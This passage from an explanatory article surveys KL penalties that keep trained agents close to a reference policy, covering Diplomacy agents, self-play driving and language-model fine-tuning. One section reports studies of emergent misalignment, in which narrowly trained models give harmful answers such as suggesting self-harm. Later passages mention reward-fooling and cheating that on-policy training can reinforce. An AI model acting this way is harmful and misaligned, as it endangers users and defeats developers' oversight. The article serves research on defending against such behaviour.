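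The same researchers also trained an agent that started from the human imitation network but had no penalty for moving away from it. This agent predicted human moves less and less well as training went on, so starting at the reference was not enough to keep it close. Diplodocus-High, which had the penalty, kept its accuracy and improved its score.

But the Diplodocus agents were only loosely anchored when they played. They modelled the other players as fairly human in style, but after the first turn they chose their own moves with λ at 0.0001. The tournament is therefore better evidence that an anchored model predicts people's moves well than that a tightly anchored agent wins.

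### Driving among recorded drivers

In driving, too, self-play can produce habits that work among copies of the same agent but not among people, such as passing very close at speed. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained simulated drivers whose only reward was 1 for reaching a destination. They added a penalty on KL(π0‖π), where π0 was a network trained to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. The penalty had a weight of 0.06 in the loss, against 0.94 for the reward.

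They tested the drivers among copies of themselves and also among recorded human drivers, who followed their original paths whatever the tested car did.

| Test | Imitation network | Self-play, no penalty | Self-play with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scenes, among copies: reached the goal | 50.2% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Familiar scenes, among copies: collided | 14.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| New scenes, among recorded people: reached the goal | 44.0% | 67.4% | 76.3% |
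| New scenes, among recorded people: collided | 14.4% | 27.3% | 14.7% |
| New scenes, among recorded people: left the road | 19.1% | 7.0% | 9.3% |

The penalty nearly halved the collision rate when the cars drove among recorded human drivers, but made almost no difference to success when they drove among copies of themselves. The anchored cars also followed human paths more closely, with an average distance from the recorded position of 0.54, compared with 1.32 without the penalty. The two versions earned nearly the same reward during training, so someone watching only the reward would not have seen that divergence from the human reference stayed small with the penalty but kept growing without it.

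The learner inherited its higher off-road rate from its reference. The recorded actions were noisy, and a simulated car that replayed them exactly left the road more than 12% of the time. The anchored learner did not copy most of these bad actions, but its off-road rate rose as Cornelisse and Vinitsky increased the weight of the penalty.

In 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues used a much faster simulator to repeat the idea with 20 billion steps of self-play instead of 140 million. At-fault collisions fell, as reported earlier, and the remaining collisions were milder. The share with a change in speed above 15 miles per hour, where the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23.3% to 2.0% (about one crash). The anchored cars also kept much closer to a human pace, with their average error along the direction of travel falling from 13.3 metres to 5.6.

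Anchoring to thirty minutes of human driving raised a standard realism score from 0.680 to 0.725, and more data didn't raise it further. Ten minutes was too little, since the share of clean trips among recorded people fell to 94.1%, below the 96.7% for cars without an anchor. A large imitation model trained on 52 days of driving had the most realistic style, at 0.755, but it caused collisions on 1.6% of trips, more than twice the rate of the cars anchored to half an hour of data.

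The anchor's contribution is harder to judge in related work by Chang and colleagues. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that the training scenes in that work also contained recorded pedestrians and cyclists, from which the learner could have picked up human habits. Their own cars trained only among copies of themselves, which makes the comparison cleaner. But on the 200 most difficult scenes, anchored cars still caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time. All of these tests took place in simulation, and recorded drivers can't brake or swerve when a car cuts in.

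### Broad misconduct after narrow training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a language model trained to write insecure code also began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, for example suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday one. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. An anchor might seem well suited to prevent it, because the training data concern one narrow subject. A penalty for moving away from the original model might let the model learn that subject and still behave well elsewhere.

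*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The models were trained on four datasets of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security, with 5,400 training examples each. The training was supervised, so the models learned to reproduce fixed answers and received no reward. The penalty was 0.1 times the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the same training examples.

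They compared the penalty with several other defences. The most successful overall added 5% more training data, chosen to work against misalignment. For each harmless example in a large collection, they calculated the loss L_good of a well-behaved model and the average loss L_bad of several deliberately misaligned ones, and ranked the examples by

$$\frac{L_{\mathrm{bad}} - L_{\mathrm{good}}}{L_{\mathrm{good}} + \varepsilon},$$

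where ε is a small constant that stops chance low values of L_good from dominating. High-ranking examples are ones that a misaligned model finds much harder to reproduce. The researchers removed refusals from the list, because training on too many of them made the models' answers less coherent. None of the misaligned models had seen the dataset that the defence was meant to counter.

The table shows the percentage of answers to general questions that a judge model rated as both misaligned and coherent.

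| Training data | 7B, no defence | 7B, KL penalty | 7B, selected data | 32B, no defence | 32B, KL penalty | 32B, selected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Law | 25.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 40.8 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| Medicine | 19.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 35.4 | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 40.8 | 2.9 | 5.7 |

The penalty removed 86% to 100% of the broad misalignment. Selected data did slightly better on the smaller model, but the penalty did better on three of the four datasets for the larger one. Answers were also more coherent with the penalty. On the smaller model, at most 2.3% of general answers were incoherent with the penalty, compared with 11% to 15% with selected data.

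Kaczér and colleagues still prefer selected data, partly because they wanted a defence that lets customers train a model on any narrow task they choose, including the harmful ones in these datasets. With selected data, the smaller model gave harmful answers within the training subject as often as with no defence. The penalty also reduced those answers, for example from 51.6% to 25.7% for code and from 51.7% to 35.8% for medicine. If the aim is to keep the original model's behaviour, that reduction is a benefit, though more than a third of the medical answers were still harmful.

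The penalty may work partly by making the model learn less from narrow training data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that broad misalignment usually rose as a model's loss on the narrow training data fell. None of the learning-rate schedules they tried produced a model that had learned this data equally well but behaved clearly better elsewhere. But learning less can't easily explain everything Kaczér and colleagues saw, because on the smaller model the penalty reduced harmful answers within the training subject by 31% to 62%, and broad misalignment by more than 90%.

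The penalty can also block harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues invented an algebra task in which the operators swap meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. On the three versions with swapped operators, ordinary training raised the smaller model's accuracy from 0–1% to 30–38%. With the penalty, accuracy didn't improve. The other defences did about as well as ordinary training.

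The objective alone doesn't seem to require such a complete failure. Even if the original model gives the correct next token a probability of one in a million, minimising the cross-entropy plus 0.1 × KL(π‖π0) would raise it to about 69%. The failure may come from how the code scaled the two terms or how training proceeded, so other settings might do better. The penalty also didn't hinder learning on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, where the original model scored 0%, ordinary training reached 41.6%, and training with the penalty reached 44.6%.

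Kaczér and colleagues ran only one reinforcement learning experiment, which tested whether a model could still learn school mathematics under a KL penalty. A 3-billion-parameter model trained using GRPO improved from 66.3% to 90.7% without the penalty. With the penalty weight β at 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, it reached 87.7%, 78.3% and 61.3%. This kind of training can also cause emergent misalignment, but the experiment didn't measure misalignment, so it doesn't establish whether a KL penalty prevents it in reinforcement learning.

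In supervised training, the protection may also be short-lived. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, found that a KL penalty suppressed broad misalignment, but that it returned after very little further training without the penalty. Soligo and colleagues argue that broad misalignment takes a smaller change to a model's parameters than misalignment on one subject alone, and is more stable. If so, ordinary training tends to move the model out of the state the penalty keeps it in. A company that used the penalty in one round of training but not the next could quickly lose the benefit.

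These measurements are also sensitive to details of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in answer length accounted for most of the effect when a few well-behaved examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately. With lengths equalised, the models could go back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour as the training data changed. Most of the figures from Kaczér and colleagues come from single runs, so the large reductions are more trustworthy than the exact ranking of the defences.

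### Whether developers still use the penalty

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models were trained with a KL penalty towards a base model, which was a fair description of training on human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, could also include a term that rewarded the model for still predicting its original training text. InstructGPT's developers added this term to limit the loss of older abilities, which suggests that they didn't expect the KL penalty alone to prevent this.

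Wu and colleagues say that most systems trained on rewards that a program can check, including DeepSeek-R1, still use GRPO with a standard KL penalty. But the penalty is no longer universal in research. One of the Qwen Pilot Team's two training methods had no penalty, Tang and Munos used a very weak one, and *Scaling Up RL* kept resetting the reference.

These examples show that reinforcement learning on language models doesn't always include an anchor. They don't settle whether leading models are trained with one, because none of them describes how a company trained its main commercial model.

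The usual argument for weakening the penalty is that it slows learning and is less needed when the reward is accurate. Two sets of mathematics runs fit this argument. In those of Kaczér and colleagues, every increase in β lowered accuracy, and in those of Ackermann and colleagues, the penalty helped only when the reward could be fooled. But a program that accurately marks the final number gives no reward for honesty, politeness or refusing dangerous requests, so whether the model keeps those behaviours depends on how far training moves it for other reasons.

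### Staying close without a penalty

Training without a KL penalty may move a model less than expected. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They compared supervised training with GRPO, which they ran without a KL penalty and rewarded only for success. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested each on its new task and on unrelated older ones.

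Models trained with reinforcement learning got better at the new task with hardly any change in their performance on the older ones. Models given supervised training also improved on the new task, but became substantially worse at the older ones. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised training came with a sharp fall in older abilities.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to the source of the training examples. Reinforcement learning of this kind is *on-policy*, meaning the model learns from answers it has just produced. Training can make those answers more or less likely, but the model can't learn directly from an answer it never produces. Supervised training can push the model towards any answer in the dataset, even one very different from its own.

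Suppose a model solves a problem by method X 30% of the time and by method Y 10% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. A model that is always right must be at least ln(1/0.4) ≈ 0.92 nats from the original, measured by KL(π‖π0). It reaches this minimum by using X 75% of the time and Y 25% of the time, which keeps their original ratio. Training on a dataset that always uses Y also makes the model always right, but moves it ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats from the original. If the dataset instead always uses a correct method that the original model tried only once in 1,000 attempts, the distance is 6.9 nats.

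*RL's Razor* is the claim that on-policy training favours the solution closest to the original model among those that earn a high reward. Shenfeld and colleagues prove this for policy gradients in a simplified setting. Real updates needn't reach exactly the closest solution, because a method that is more common at the start can reinforce itself, as the cheating answers did in Moya and colleagues' simulation.

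To test whether closeness itself prevents forgetting, the researchers ran a small experiment with images. They first trained a network to recognise clothes and to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. For an even digit, any even number counted as a correct output, so many different policies were equally correct. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how well it still recognised clothes. Its divergence from the original network on the digits, measured as KL(π0‖π), explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method.

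Supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. That is good evidence that what matters is how far the model moves, and that reinforcement learning has no other special protection. The relationship was weaker in the language models, where divergence explained 71% of the variation. (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives only the higher figure, without saying that it comes from the small image experiment.)

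In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the penalty itself reduces forgetting. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction-following, general knowledge or arithmetic, then measured how much performance the models had lost on other tasks, including two safety tests. They ran GRPO with β at 0.05 and again with no penalty. The balance between learning and forgetting was about the same in both cases, except for Llama models trained on instruction-following. Supervised training caused more forgetting than GRPO with or without the penalty.

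Chen and colleagues also found that training on correct answers from the original model wasn't enough to prevent forgetting. Generating new answers before each pass through the data helped substantially, even in supervised training. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar advantage for fresh data when training models to give shorter answers. Models that learned from newly generated answers throughout kept their accuracy. A version that refreshed its data only seven times, over the equivalent of 350 training steps, shortened its answers less and lost a lot of accuracy. So how fresh the data has to be seems to depend on the task.

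These experiments suggest that a KL penalty often adds little to how well a language model keeps its older abilities when it trains briefly on its own answers with an accurate reward. They are weaker evidence about whether the model keeps behaving in ways people trust, because most of the tests of forgetting measured knowledge and skills, and average scores can hide rare misconduct. On-policy training also favours the high-reward behaviour closest to what the model already does, and that behaviour may be a form of cheating it occasionally tries.

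Agents trained on-policy do not always stay near their starting point either. The unpenalised agents that Laidlaw and colleagues trained on flawed rewards ended up much worse than their references. The Diplomacy agent that started from human play without a penalty also learned from games it generated itself, although its policy network copied search results instead of following a simple policy gradient. It lost much of its resemblance to human players.
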